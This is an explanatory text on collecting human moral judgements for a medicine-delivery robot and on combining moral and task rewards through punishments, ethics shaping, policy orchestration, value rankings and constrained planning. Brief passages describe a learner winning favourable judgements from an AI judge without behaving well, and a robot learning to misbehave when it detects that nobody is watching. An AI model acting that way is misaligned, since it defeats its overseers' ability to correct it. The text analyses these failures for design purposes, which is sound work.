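Most of the 62 papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed do not specify who decides what is right. When they sorted the papers by whose ethics the learner should follow, only 14 went into one of five named groups.

| Who decides | Papers | Drawback, according to the reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Designer, developer or researcher | 4 | Their biases may conflict with those of the thousands of people affected |
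| Expert or demonstrator | 3 | May teach a single moral view |
| Team of humans and machines | 3 | Someone still has to find out what the machine has learned |
| Cooperating person | 2 | The same |
| User | 2 | Too much customisation makes the system tiresome to use |

Designers are the easiest judges to find, and they know what the robot can sense and do. Experts know facts that other people don't, and a nurse can tell the designer how long a dose can safely wait, but that doesn't settle how much a family should mind having a robot on the carpet.

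Users live with the robot, so they have the best claim to decide matters that affect only themselves. Vishwanath and colleagues note that letting users specify the ethics also shifts responsibility from the developer to them. In a shared home, though, letting the owner specify the ethics gives the owner power over everyone else. The patient may want the medicine quickly and the parent may want the robot off the carpet, while the child, who bears most of the risk, is too young to answer questions about it.

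Researchers sometimes ask outsiders to judge on behalf of the person affected. In *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation* (2026), two groups of 40 people each watched 20 overhead videos of a person following a robot. They rated how competent they thought the follower found the robot. At 3 dollars for about 15 minutes, such judgements are cheap, but they are guesses about someone else's opinion. Viewers may also see things from above that the follower could not.

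Using judgements from a large sample of the public helps keep the robot from learning one household's quirks, although few of the people sampled will ever meet the robot. Another AI can judge every move of every run at little cost, as a language model did when it scored medical answers for Zeng and colleagues. Its standards still come from the people who wrote its training text and instructions, and a learner may find ways to get favourable judgements without behaving well.

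Judges tend to approve of what they would have done themselves, so the choice of judges largely determines the moral standard. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, 34 people chose whom a self-driving car should save and then rated an AI's choice. They found the AI's choice far more acceptable when it matched their own.

### How many judges

Suppose each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, and the judges make their mistakes independently. The probability that a majority of three is right is

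0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. A majority of five is right 94.2 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out this effect for votes in 1785.

The improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. Suppose the camera angle hides the child in one clip in ten, and every judge gets those clips wrong. If each judge is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, each must be right 88.9 per cent of the time on the other clips. The majority then does less well:

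| Number of judges | Right, with independent mistakes | Right, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% at most |

Adding judges reduces the random mistakes but not the shared one in ten. A bias can even make a larger panel less accurate. If judges are right only 40 per cent of the time on some kind of case, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of five 32 per cent. Several copies of one language model will share most of their errors, so they add little to a single copy. The designer would do better to find judges with different backgrounds and show them the scene from different angles.

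Extra judges also leave less money for more cases. A budget of 1,000 answers covers 1,000 cases with one judge each, or 200 with five. A reward model learns from many similar cases, which smooths out some random errors, so covering more cases may be the better use of the money. But with only one judge per case, researchers can't tell whether people disagree. A reasonable compromise is to have several people judge a shared set of cases and one person judge each of the others.

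Paying judges for accuracy can make their answers less independent. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people bet on whether a robot would succeed, and their pay depended on whether the study counted its behaviour as a success. The researchers warn that participants may have bet according to what they expected the study to count as success, rather than by their own standard. Judges who earned a bonus for agreeing with the majority would likewise have an incentive to predict the majority's answer instead of giving their own.

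### Which cases they see

Suppose a child runs onto the carpet while the medicine robot is crossing it in one of every 1,000 deliveries, on average. This will happen about ten times in 10,000 recorded deliveries, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it won't happen in a given 1,000. At ten deliveries a day, recording 10,000 takes nearly three years. The judges would spend almost all their time on uneventful deliveries, and if they objected only to those ten, a reward model that rated every delivery acceptable would match their judgements 99.9 per cent of the time.

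The designer therefore has to seek out rare moral cases by simulating or staging them, saving near misses, or asking households to report anything that worried them. The designer should also record how common each kind of case is in the home. If half the clips show a child running in, the event is 500 times as frequent in the data as in the home. A robot that learned from these clips how often to expect a child would stop too often, although the imbalance wouldn't distort what it learned to do when a child appears. The designer can restore the true proportions by counting each clip with a child as 0.002 of a case and each ordinary clip as about 2.

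### Descriptions, videos and real robots

Judgements about rare cases are easiest to collect with written scenes or videos. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), participants read ten scenes in which someone asks a robot to do something risky in a setting such as a hospital or warehouse. The robot obeys, refuses out of concern for people, or proposes a safer alternative. *Designing for Difference* (2025), a study meant to supply criteria for training robots, showed participants videos of a robot helping someone put away the shopping. A person in a full-body suit played the robot, and participants knew this. Both methods let people judge conduct that a robot can't perform yet, or that nobody would want it to try.

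People may judge a description differently from the real thing. According to *Goodness behind a wheel*, this can happen because written scenes leave out context and may not arouse the emotions that usually accompany moral judgement, because readers fill the gaps in different ways, and because small changes of wording can alter the answers. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) reports seven experiments with written scenes, in which people held a robot more responsible for bad consequences than for good ones when the text described it as having a mind. "The robot decided to cross" may therefore get a different rating from "the robot crossed". *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots’ (Im)Moral Behaviors*, however, reports experiments, including some with face-to-face meetings, in which different explanations of a robot's ambiguous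 act had only limited effects on how responsible people thought it was.

The most striking evidence of a gap between judgement and action comes from a 2016 experiment, *Virtual Morality*, about whether to push a man to his death to save several others. Of the participants who read about the dilemma, 10 per cent found pushing acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it, but 63.3 per cent of those who faced it in virtual reality pushed him. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a recent review, describes a later study that found the same pattern both in participants who had drunk alcohol and in those who had not.

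These experiments compare what people say with what they do, but a robot's designer needs to know whether a parent who approves of a crossing on paper would still approve on seeing it. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) comes closer to testing this. People followed a physical robot's spoken instructions for a repair involving wires and a lamp, and the researchers compared their ratings with those from an earlier online study of the same system. The average helpfulness rating did not differ significantly (4.60 in person and 4.21 online), but the rating for trust and competence was lower in person, at 4.87 compared with 5.74 online. Because the ratings come from two separate studies, something other than the robot's physical presence may explain the difference, and neither helpfulness nor trust is a moral judgement. Still,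 the result suggests that some judgements made online carry over to a physical robot better than others.

Other research on robots also has mixed results. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) cites one study in which people let a real robot come closer than a virtual one, and another in which trust did not differ significantly between the two. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) notes that videos often leave out motor noise and the feeling of having a machine in the room, but that recent meta-analyses find the differences can be subtle and context-dependent.

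A designer can handle this uncertainty by having people judge most cases on video and then re-enacting a sample of those cases in front of them with the real robot. If the verdicts change mainly when the robot moves fast or passes close to someone, the designer should collect judgements about speed and distance in person. Each person should judge several cases of each kind because, as *Beyond Trolleyology* notes, a single answer contains a lot of measurement error.

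### Ratings, comparisons and corrections

A judge can rate one run, compare two, or correct the robot while it works. A rating shows how strongly the judge feels and, if the scale has a clear zero, whether the run was good or bad. But people use scales differently, and one parent's 5 may be another's 7. In *When Robots Say No*, the researchers converted each trust rating *T*, from 1 to 7, into (*T* − 1)/6 and used the average as the standard level of trust. This conversion doesn't make a cautious person's 5 mean the same as a generous person's. The study also had separate scales for appropriateness, safety, trust, empathy, blame and perceived risk. Asking separate questions helps to show why a judge dislikes a run.

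Comparisons avoid the problem of personal scales, because the judge only has to pick the better of two runs. Learning methods usually convert the answers into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

*P*(*A* preferred to *B*) = e^*R*(*A*) / (e^*R*(*A*) + e^*R*(*B*))

where *R* is the total reward of a run. If people prefer run *A* 70 per cent of the time, its reward must be higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Since comparisons leave the zero point open, the designer should also ask whether each run was acceptable.

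Corrections are the most informative kind of answer when they come in time. A parent who steers the robot onto the detour picks one of its possible actions. With four equally likely options, that choice carries 2 bits, while a comparison carries at most 1. But stopping the robot also changes what happens. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* points out that a person who intervenes when a robot grabs the wrong object takes away its chance to recover and succeed.

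Corrections also show only which action is best. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*. These choices fit any reward that ranks *a* first, so they don't show whether *b* is better than *c*. Records of ordinary human behaviour have the same limitation.

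The exact question matters for every form of feedback. In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, people were more likely to say it was acceptable to harm one person to save others than to say they would do it themselves. A dataset that mixes answers to "Was this acceptable?" and "Would you have done this?" therefore has no clear meaning.

### What an average hides

Suppose the robot crosses the carpet slowly while a child sits at the far edge. Seventy per cent of the judges approve (+1) and 30 per cent disapprove (−1). The average is

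0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = +0.4

A robot that receives only this number learns that people mildly approve of the crossing, although nobody's approval was mild and nearly a third of the judges objected. It would have received the same number if everyone had moved a slider to +0.4. Comparisons have the same problem, because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't distinguish between 70 per cent of people always preferring the crossing and everyone preferring it 70 per cent of the time.

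The calculation for majorities assumed that each case has a right answer that the judges sometimes miss, but people may disagree because they care about different things. In that case, adding judges would only measure the split more precisely. To find out why the judges disagree, the designer has to record who gave which answer.

### Learning separate value systems

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have developed a way to do this in three papers. They separate what a value means from how much it matters to someone. Everyone in the society shares one reward function for each value, and each person *j* has a set of weights that add up to 1:

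*R*ⱼ = *w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + …

They call the shared rewards a grounding and the preferences produced by the weights a value system. Suppose the values for the medicine robot are promptness and caution. The crossing scores −4 for promptness and −3 for caution, and the detour scores −6 and 0. Hurried people give promptness a weight of 0.7, and cautious people give it 0.3.

| Value system | Crossing | Detour | Preferred route |
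|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried (0.7, 0.3) | −3.7 | −4.2 | Crossing |
| Cautious (0.3, 0.7) | −3.3 | −1.8 | Detour |
| Average, with 70% hurried (0.58, 0.42) | −3.58 | −3.48 | Detour |

What the robot does depends on how the judgements are averaged. Averaging the approvals and disapprovals favours the crossing, because more people approve of it, while averaging the weights favours the detour, because the cautious people's preference is three times as strong. Averaging the weights also assumes that one person's 1.5 points can be compared with another's 0.5.

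In their paper on agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn the shared meanings of the values from pairs of runs, each labelled with a number for how much better one run serves a given value. They then infer how much weight each person gives each value from that person's behaviour. They tested this in two simulations, one of a firefighter balancing professional practice against saving lives no matter what, and one of drivers choosing routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned value systems predicted the simulated firefighters' preferences with over 99 per cent accuracy, and the method estimated weights of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.201 and 0.800.

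The method reproduced the simulated drivers' routes almost exactly, but it did not always recover their weights. For a driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, it found 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so several sets of weights lead to the same routes. The wrong weights could lead to the wrong choices if circumstances change. A parent who always chooses the detour may be protecting the child or may dislike the noise of the wheels on the hall floor. The robot can learn which only from cases where the two reasons conflict, so the designer should include such cases on purpose.

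Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, had already used the idea to divide people into groups. Their program starts with a rough division and repeats two steps. It assigns each person to the group whose weights best predict that person's answers, then adjusts each group's weights, along with the shared meanings, to fit its members better. Occasional random changes help it escape poor divisions. Its score rises when it predicts people's choices well and keeps the groups' preferences distinct.

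They applied it to 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes. A single value system predicted 80.7 per cent of the choices, and three predicted 84.5 per cent. About 262 travellers cared mostly about comfort, 88 mostly about time and 38 mostly about cost.

The improvement is small, about one more correct prediction for every three travellers, and adding groups generally improves the fit. Better evidence that the groups are real comes from information the program never used. The proportion of business travellers in the time group was more than twice the overall proportion, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group. The comfort result is less certain because neither route was clearly more comfortable in 28 per cent of cases, and the program may have resolved those cases in whichever way made comfort explain the choices.

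A robot that can predict people's choices still needs a policy for acting on them. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) adds a policy for each group. While the learner practises, the program regularly shows pairs of the learner's recent runs to randomly selected people. They choose the run they prefer overall and the run that better serves each value. The program then updates the groups, weights and policies.

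The people in this study were also simulated, 15 in a firefighting task and 28 in a driving task. The researchers compared the method with an earlier version that learned only from a fixed set of comparisons, and with a rival that started from many evenly spaced sets of weights. The first two columns of figures show how many of each person's held-out comparisons the methods predicted. The last column shows the largest loss from the groups' policies in firefighting, compared with the best available policies.

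| Method | Firefighting, predicted | Driving, predicted | Largest loss in firefighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparisons only | 91.5% | 77.1% | 46.65 |
| Rival method | 92.2% | 89.0% | 1.24 |
| New method, with questions during learning | 96.8% | 90.8% | 0.17 |

Trained on a fixed set of comparisons, the program predicted more than nine in ten firefighting preferences correctly, but the policies it produced were useless. The learned rewards fitted the runs in the dataset but were wrong for other behaviour the learner could produce. Judges therefore need to see what the robot does as it learns, as well as clips prepared in advance.

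The new method found four or five groups in the firefighting task, which had five value systems, and four to six in the driving task, which had 14. It therefore still averages over people within a group. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also report that two groups with different preferences sometimes ended up with the same policy, and that real applications would need fewer questions.

Two of the method's assumptions would matter in a home. It assumes that people roughly agree on what each value means, but one parent may take "caution" to mean never touching the child and another to mean never frightening the child. It also assumes that the weight a person gives each value stays the same in every situation, though the researchers suggest studying value systems that depend on context.

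Separating the groups also doesn't settle which policy the robot should follow. If a hurried patient and a cautious parent share a hall, the robot can't both cross the carpet and take the detour. A designer could let each household choose in matters that affect only its adult members, but set a minimum level of caution around children and visitors for all households. Setting these rules is a moral decision that the program can't make by finding better groups.

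### A record to keep with the judgements

Vishwanath and colleagues urge researchers to report the ethical assumptions behind their systems, because others who build on the work may otherwise spread its biases. A short record kept with the feedback would do much of this. Here is an example for the medicine robot, with invented figures:

| What to record | Entry for the medicine robot |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Judging routes and help with dropped objects, but not decisions about doses |
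| Judges | 60 adults from 20 households that have the robot, and 40 other adults |
| People affected but not asked | Young children and visitors; parents answered for their own children |
| Cases | 500 ordinary runs chosen at random, and 500 simulated runs in which a child enters the robot's path |
| True frequency | The child enters in about 1 run in 1,000 |
| What the judges saw | 20-second videos with sound, from two angles |
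| Check against real conduct | 100 runs re-enacted with the real robot and a doll; 91 verdicts unchanged |
| Exact questions | "Which run would you rather have in your home?" and "Was each run acceptable?" |
| Answers per case | Five for each of 200 shared cases, one for each of the other 800 |
| Disagreement | For crossing with a child at the far edge, 140 of 200 answers were "acceptable" and 60 were "not acceptable" |
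| Missing answers | Stored separately from "acceptable", with a note of whether anyone was watching |
| Payment | By the hour, with no bonus for agreement |
| Known gaps | No homes with pets or wheelchair users |
| Version | Date of collection and version of the robot's software |

The dataset should store every answer separately, with a code for the person who gave it. A later designer can then regroup the judges, give the parents' answers more weight or drop a badly worded question, none of which is possible if the dataset holds only an average, such as +0.4. Storing separate answers puts privacy at risk, because coded answers and videos from one household may reveal who lives there, who is ill and how they treat each other. The designer should keep the key to the codes separate from the data and let people withdraw their answers.

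## Weighing moral feedback against the robot's task

After turning people's judgements into a moral reward, a designer has to decide how to weigh it against the 10 points for delivering the medicine. The simplest method is to add the moral reward to the task reward and let the robot maximise the sum.

### How large a punishment has to be

The short route is worth 6 points and the detour 4, so a punishment for crossing the play area changes the robot's choice only if it is larger than 2. With a punishment of 1.9 the robot always crosses, and with 2.1 it never does. In general, a punishment *p* works if

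*p* > (*V*₁ − *V*₂) / *q*

Here *V*₁ is the value of the best plan that includes the wrong act, *V*₂ is the value of the best plan that avoids it, and *q* is the probability that someone notices the act. If a parent notices only one crossing in ten, the punishment has to exceed 20.

A punishment of 21 is then large enough on average, since crossing is worth 6 − 2.1 = 3.9, but the robot updates its estimate after each trip. Suppose its estimate for crossing is 6 and its learning rate is 0.5. The first punished crossing earns −15 and lowers the estimate to −4.5, so the robot switches to the detour. If it still tries the short route occasionally, three unnoticed crossings in a row raise the estimate to about 4.7, and it starts crossing again. A lower learning rate would average over more trips, but the robot would also learn more slowly. If the robot can tell whether anyone is watching, it can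 also learn a separate value for unwatched crossings, where *q* is 0 and no punishment is large enough.

As with the blocked detour, a fixed punishment fails if the alternative to crossing gets bad enough. Suppose a dose is useless unless it arrives within five moves. The detour takes six, so the robot's best alternative is to stay on its charger for 0 points, and the punishment has to exceed 6. If the designer raises the reward for urgent deliveries to 50, crossing is worth 46, so the punishment has to exceed that.

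Raising the delivery reward does not affect the choice of route if both routes earn it in full, because both gain the same amount. With discounting, the faster route gains more. At γ = 0.9, the short route beats the detour by 2.6 points when a delivery earns 10, and by 15.1 when it earns 100. A designer who multiplies the delivery reward by ten to encourage deliveries may therefore make a previously effective punishment too weak.

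Some people would want the robot to cross, slowly, if the patient needed an inhaler. Adding the rewards together allows such exceptions, but when they happen depends on the size of each reward, and the designer may never have thought about those cases.

### Learning the punishment from ordinary behaviour

Setting punishments by hand also requires the designer to think of every wrong act. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, try to avoid this by calculating rewards and penalties from records of human behaviour. They assume that most human behaviour is ethical whatever its goal, so the people recorded don't have to be doing the robot's task and could be shopping or wandering about. They want the records to cover varied goals so that habits tied to one goal don't distort the result.

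The program first builds a human policy, *h*(*a*), which is the probability that a person would take action *a* in a given state. It counts how often people took each action there and subtracts the average count, which gives a score Δ(*a*) for each action. The scores add up to zero, and Wu and Lin's formula then reduces to

*h*(*a*) ∝ (*C* / (1 − *C*))^Δ(*a*)

where *C* is the confidence placed in each record. They set *C* to 0.95, so every extra point of Δ makes an action 19 times as probable. Suppose the records show three people at the edge of the play area, of whom two went round and one crossed. The scores are 0.5 and −0.5, and *h* gives crossing a probability of 5 per cent.

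This formula exaggerates majorities. If six people out of ten went round and four crossed, the scores are 1 and −1, and the probability of crossing falls to 0.3 per cent. The formula comes from work on noisy feedback in which only one action is correct, so it treats the four who crossed as mistaken. Applied to moral habits, it can make a common choice look like one that people almost never make.

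The robot's own policy, π(*a*), gives more probability to actions with higher estimates. With estimates of 6 for crossing and 4 for the detour, and a standard setting for how sharply it favours the better one, the robot crosses with a probability of 88 per cent. The program measures how far the two policies differ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D* = Σ π(*a*) ln(π(*a*) / *h*(*a*))

*D* is 0 if the policies are identical. Here it is 0.88 ln(0.88/0.05) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.95), or about 2.28. The program uses *D* in two rules:

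- If the robot is more likely than people to take an action, and people almost never take it, the robot loses *c*ₙ*D* points for taking it.
- If the robot is less likely than people to take an action, and people nearly always take it, the robot gains *c*ₚ*D* points for taking it.

The designer chooses the weights *c*ₙ and *c*ₚ and the cut-offs for "almost never" and "nearly always". In all other cases the extra reward is zero, so the robot can differ from people in ordinary habits without losing reward. The penalty rule covers acts such as running into someone, and the bonus rule covers omissions, such as walking past a walking stick that almost anyone would pick up.

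With *c*ₙ = 1, the penalty for crossing starts at 2.28, just over the threshold of 2, but shrinks as the robot's policy approaches the human one. When the robot is equally likely to take either route, *D* is only 0.83, so the robot ends up preferring the detour only if *c*ₙ is above about 2.4. For the urgent dose, *c*ₙ would have to be above about 7.2. The designer therefore still has to decide how much wrong acts matter when setting *c*ₙ, even though there is no longer a need to list them.

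The bonus shrinks in the same way and stops once the robot picks up the stick as readily as people do. The robot therefore has less to gain from knocking the stick down again than it would with a fixed reward of 5.

Wu and Lin's main test, Grab a Milk, takes place on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. A robot starts in one corner and has to reach milk in the opposite corner, at least 18 moves away. Sixteen babies are in the room, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square comforts it, while entering a quiet baby's square hurts it. The robot gets 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 point for each move that doesn't reach it. The babies don't affect this task reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so a robot can often treat the babies better without taking extra moves.

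Over 1,000 runs, a learner with ethics shaping hurt fewer babies and comforted more of them than one without it, and it learned the route about as quickly. It also comforted more babies than the people in the data did. Those people responded only to babies next to them, whereas the learner could plan a route past several.

However, Wu and Lin generated the human data with a program whose random walks avoided quiet babies and went to adjacent crying ones, each with a probability of 0.95. The test shows that the method can recover a moral rule from noisy data produced by following that rule, but not that real people's behaviour reflects the rule. Two driving tests have the same limitation. In one, the learner hit fewer injured cats with no significant increase in collisions. In the other, it rescued more confused elderly people from the road but drove slightly worse.

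The assumption that most behaviour is ethical is doubtful too. Rodriguez-Soto and three co-authors pointed out in 2022 that methods which learn ethics by observing people presume that those people behave ethically. Many drivers speed, and most people walk past litter. Even good human behaviour can be a poor guide for a robot. Adults often walk across play areas, but they can step over a child's hand and a robot on wheels can't. The penalty rule also treats rare behaviour as wrong. People hardly ever stand at the robot's charging station, so the medicine robot could lose points for recharging.

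### Switching between two policies

A designer can train two policies and choose between them while the robot works, rather than combining the rewards before training. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) did this in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* with the Pac-Man player that learned to leave ghosts alone. One policy maximises the game's points. The other follows a constraint that the learner infers from demonstrations using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. An orchestrator picks one of the two policies at every step.

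In the game, eating a special capsule lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for a short time, for 200 points each. The demonstrations came from 100 games in which the player avoided this. Here too a program stood in for people. The researchers trained a player with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost and had it move at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. These are the game's rewards and the weights that the learner inferred:

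| Event | Reward in the game | Inferred weight, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a dot | +10 | +2.84 |
| Clears the maze | +500 | +55.07 |
| Eats a ghost | +200 | −970.59 |
| Gets caught by a ghost | −500 | −234.34 |

(Knoks and Slavkovik reprint the weight for clearing the maze as 0.5507, which is ten times too large.)

The learner clearly learned that eating ghosts was bad, but the proportions between its inferred weights are unreliable. They make eating one ghost about four times as bad as losing the game, whereas the penalty behind the demonstrations made it at most twice as bad. When the researchers ran the method on demonstrations of ordinary play, it valued eating a ghost about twice as much as clearing the maze, although the game awards less than half as much for a ghost as for clearing the maze. Different weights can produce nearly the same behaviour, as they did with the simulated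 drivers in Shanghai. Unreliable proportions matter little while the robot only imitates what it saw, but it needs accurate ones to weigh the constraint against its task.

The task policy scored an average of 1,676 points a game, while the constrained policy scored 1,269 and ate 0.03 ghosts. The highest possible score without eating ghosts was about 1,370. Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons for not always using the constrained policy, including that demonstrators may be good at showing what to avoid but poor at the task, and that they may not have demonstrated every situation.

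To choose a policy, the orchestrator looks at how far Pac-Man is from the nearest edible ghost and estimates how well each policy would do there. After each step it updates its estimate for the policy it used with the score

λ(*r*_C + γ*V*_C) + (1 − λ)(*r*_T + γ*V*_T)

where *r*_C and *r*_T are the constraint reward and task reward for the step, and *V*_C and *V*_T are the values that the two policies assign to the new situation. The designer sets λ between 0, for the task alone, and 1, for the constraint alone.

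The player ate many ghosts at every setting of λ up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22, the same kind of threshold that a simple punishment produces. After the researchers rescaled the inferred weights to match the game's points, eating a ghost counted as about −930 for the constraint and 200 for the task. These balance when 930λ = 200(1 − λ), at about λ = 0.18. The observed threshold is higher, probably because eating a ghost also affects the rest of the game.

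The medicine robot would behave similarly. If crossing is 8 points worse than the detour under the constraint reward and 2 points better under the task reward, the robot switches from crossing to the detour at λ = 0.2. For the urgent dose, where crossing is 6 points better under the task reward, it switches at about 0.43. A parent who turned a dial marked "caution" from 0.25 to 0.40 would see no change in either case.

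With moderate settings of λ, the orchestrator learned to use the task policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switch to the constrained policy while any ghost was edible, and then switch back. Because the program records which policy is in control, a person can check when the constraint was active. This was the main reason for combining the policies instead of the rewards or the demonstrations. With such a record, a parent could see that the medicine robot switched to its constrained policy when it saw a child, but not why that policy chose a particular path.

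Switching between policies has a weakness that hardly shows in Pac-Man. Each policy's value is calculated as if that policy will stay in control, but the orchestrator may switch again one step later. A medicine robot could follow its task policy to the middle of an empty carpet and switch to the constrained policy only when a child runs in, by which time it may have no good move left.

### Ranking the values

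Weights are awkward to choose, and a ranking may be easier to agree on. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, give each value its own reward and rank the values. The best policy does as well as possible on the top value, then, among policies that tie on that value, as well as possible on the next, and so on. They treat the task as one of the values, called "achievement".

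An earlier workshop paper, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, proves that in a finite environment some set of positive weights always turns such a ranking into a single reward. An ordinary learner that maximises the weighted sum will then behave as the ranking requires. If a moral value ranks above the task, and the task has a weight of 1, the moral weight *w* has to satisfy

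*w* > max (*T*′ − *T*) / (*M* − *M*′)

*T* and *M* are the task value and moral value of the policy that the ranking favours, and *T*′ and *M*′ are those of a morally worse policy. The fraction is the task value the worse policy gains for each point of moral value it loses, and the maximum is over all morally worse policies and all states. A finite environment always has a largest fraction, so a large enough weight exists.

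The medicine robot gains 2 task points by crossing. If it loses 1 moral point each time, *w* has to exceed 2, and if it loses that point only one time in ten, *w* has to exceed 20. These are the same thresholds as for a simple punishment, but the program checks every policy, so the designer doesn't have to anticipate which ones gain task points by losing moral points.

The method computes every policy that would be best under some set of positive weights, picks the one that the ranking of objectives puts first, and uses linear programming to find the smallest weights that make that policy better than all the others. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested this on a small simulated car that had to reach a destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. Safety ranked first, comfort second and the task third. A car rewarded only for the task scored 10 for the task, −20 for comfort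 and −7.5 for safety. With the computed weights, a basic Q-learner learned a policy that scored 6 for the task and lost no points for comfort or safety.

The weights were 1 for the task, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety. Safety ranked first but got the lowest weight, because each collision already lost the car 10 points and a small weight was enough to deter collisions. The weights don't measure how important the values are. The test was also easy, because a single policy was perfect on both safety and comfort. The 2026 article reports that the car behaves differently under different rankings.

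The guarantee requires a lot of computation. In artificial mazes with seven squares along each dimension, the program needed about 6 seconds for four values, nearly 12 minutes for six and 4.8 hours for seven. Each extra value also multiplied the number of states by seven, so the increase isn't due to the number of values alone. The first step took almost all the time.

The proof also requires a finite environment, a complete order over the values, and a task that does not rank first. The theorem applies to the best policy for the combined reward, so it does not guarantee the behaviour of a robot that is still learning, or of one whose moral rewards describe the values badly.

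Strict ranking, like very heavy punishment, can keep a real robot on its charger. If caution ranks above delivery, even a one-in-a-million risk of bumping into someone outweighs every delivery. A designer could avoid this by treating very small risks as zero, or by including harm to a patient who gets no medicine in the top-ranked value. But the second solution requires somebody to weigh the patient's health against the child's, which the ranking was supposed to make unnecessary.

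Knoks and Slavkovik's objection that moral priorities change with the situation applies here too. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes research on self-driving cars that partly answers it. A car's designers would specify the value priorities, places and times under which it may drive itself. Safety might always outrank comfort, while saving fuel might matter less on the way to an important meeting than on a leisure trip. Similarly, a medicine robot could have separate rankings for routine and urgent doses. Changing the ranking is quick because the slow first step already covers every possible order, but someone still has to predict which situations need their own ranking.

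Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating achievement as a moral value. They see the task as the robot's self-interest, so if achievement ranks above some moral value, the designer sometimes trains the robot to put efficiency before morality. If achievement always ranks last, the robot picks the most efficient of the morally best policies. Their description suits a game score better than a medicine delivery, which matters morally because a patient is waiting. Still, if the ranking is caution, then delivery, then helpfulness, the robot will leave the walking stick on the floor every time, because picking it up takes two moves.

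A robot can also learn several policies and choose between them later. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a robot can change its behaviour without retraining when its user's preferences change. They describe an agent by Harland and colleagues that watches how a person reacts. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its model of the person's preferences and switches to a policy that fits the revised model.

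Vamplew and colleagues also warn that a weighted sum may fail to capture what people want. Suppose crossing the carpet scores 6 for the task and −6 for caution, skirting its edge scores 5 and −4, and the detour scores 4 and 0. If caution has a weight below ⅓, crossing gets the highest total, and above ⅓ the detour does. No weight makes skirting the edge the best choice, even though a parent who asked for the fastest route that loses no more than 4 points for caution would get that route. To follow this request, the robot has to apply the limit to the whole trip instead of adding weighted points at each step. Most of these methods are efficient only for a few objectives, and most studies use two to four.

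### Limits on what the robot may do

A designer can also leave the task reward alone and restrict the policies that the robot may follow. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021), find the policy with the most task reward among those that satisfy a moral principle. Their program plans from a full description of the environment and doesn't learn by trial and error. It can apply three kinds of limit, each a simplified version of a moral theory:

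- Forbidden states, after divine command theory. The robot may not take any action that has a chance of leading to one.
- Duties, after W. D. Ross's theory that duties can conflict. Each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total may not exceed a set tolerance.
- Exemplars, after virtue ethics. In each state, the robot may take only actions that a recorded moral exemplar took there.

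The program calculates how often, on average, a policy would take each action in each state. The task reward and all three limits are simple sums or conditions on these frequencies, so linear programming can find the best permitted policy.

If the medicine robot is forbidden to be on the carpet with a child, it takes the detour, whether a delivery earns 10 points or 1,000. The detour reduces the task value by 2 points, a loss that Svegliato and colleagues call the price of morality. A designer can see this number before deciding whether the limit is worth it. The program also reports when no policy satisfies the limits. For example, forbidding any possible contact with a child might rule out every policy in a home where the child can walk up to the robot.

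A tolerance produces stranger behaviour. If each crossing counts as one neglected duty and the tolerance is 0.3 per errand, the best policy is to cross at random on 30 per cent of errands, which earns 4.6 points on average. The robot crosses as often as the tolerance permits because the limit gives it no reason to cross less. Similarly, in the researchers' driving simulations, a car with a tolerance sometimes drove faster on the first road and kept to the stricter standard afterwards.

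In those simulations, forbidding speeding reduced the task value by 15 to 20 per cent on three trips through a city. Forbidding both speeding and normal speed among many pedestrians reduced it by 21 to 28 per cent. When the car had to copy exemplars who also avoided highways, the school and the college, the loss ranged from 30 to 94 per cent, depending on the trip.

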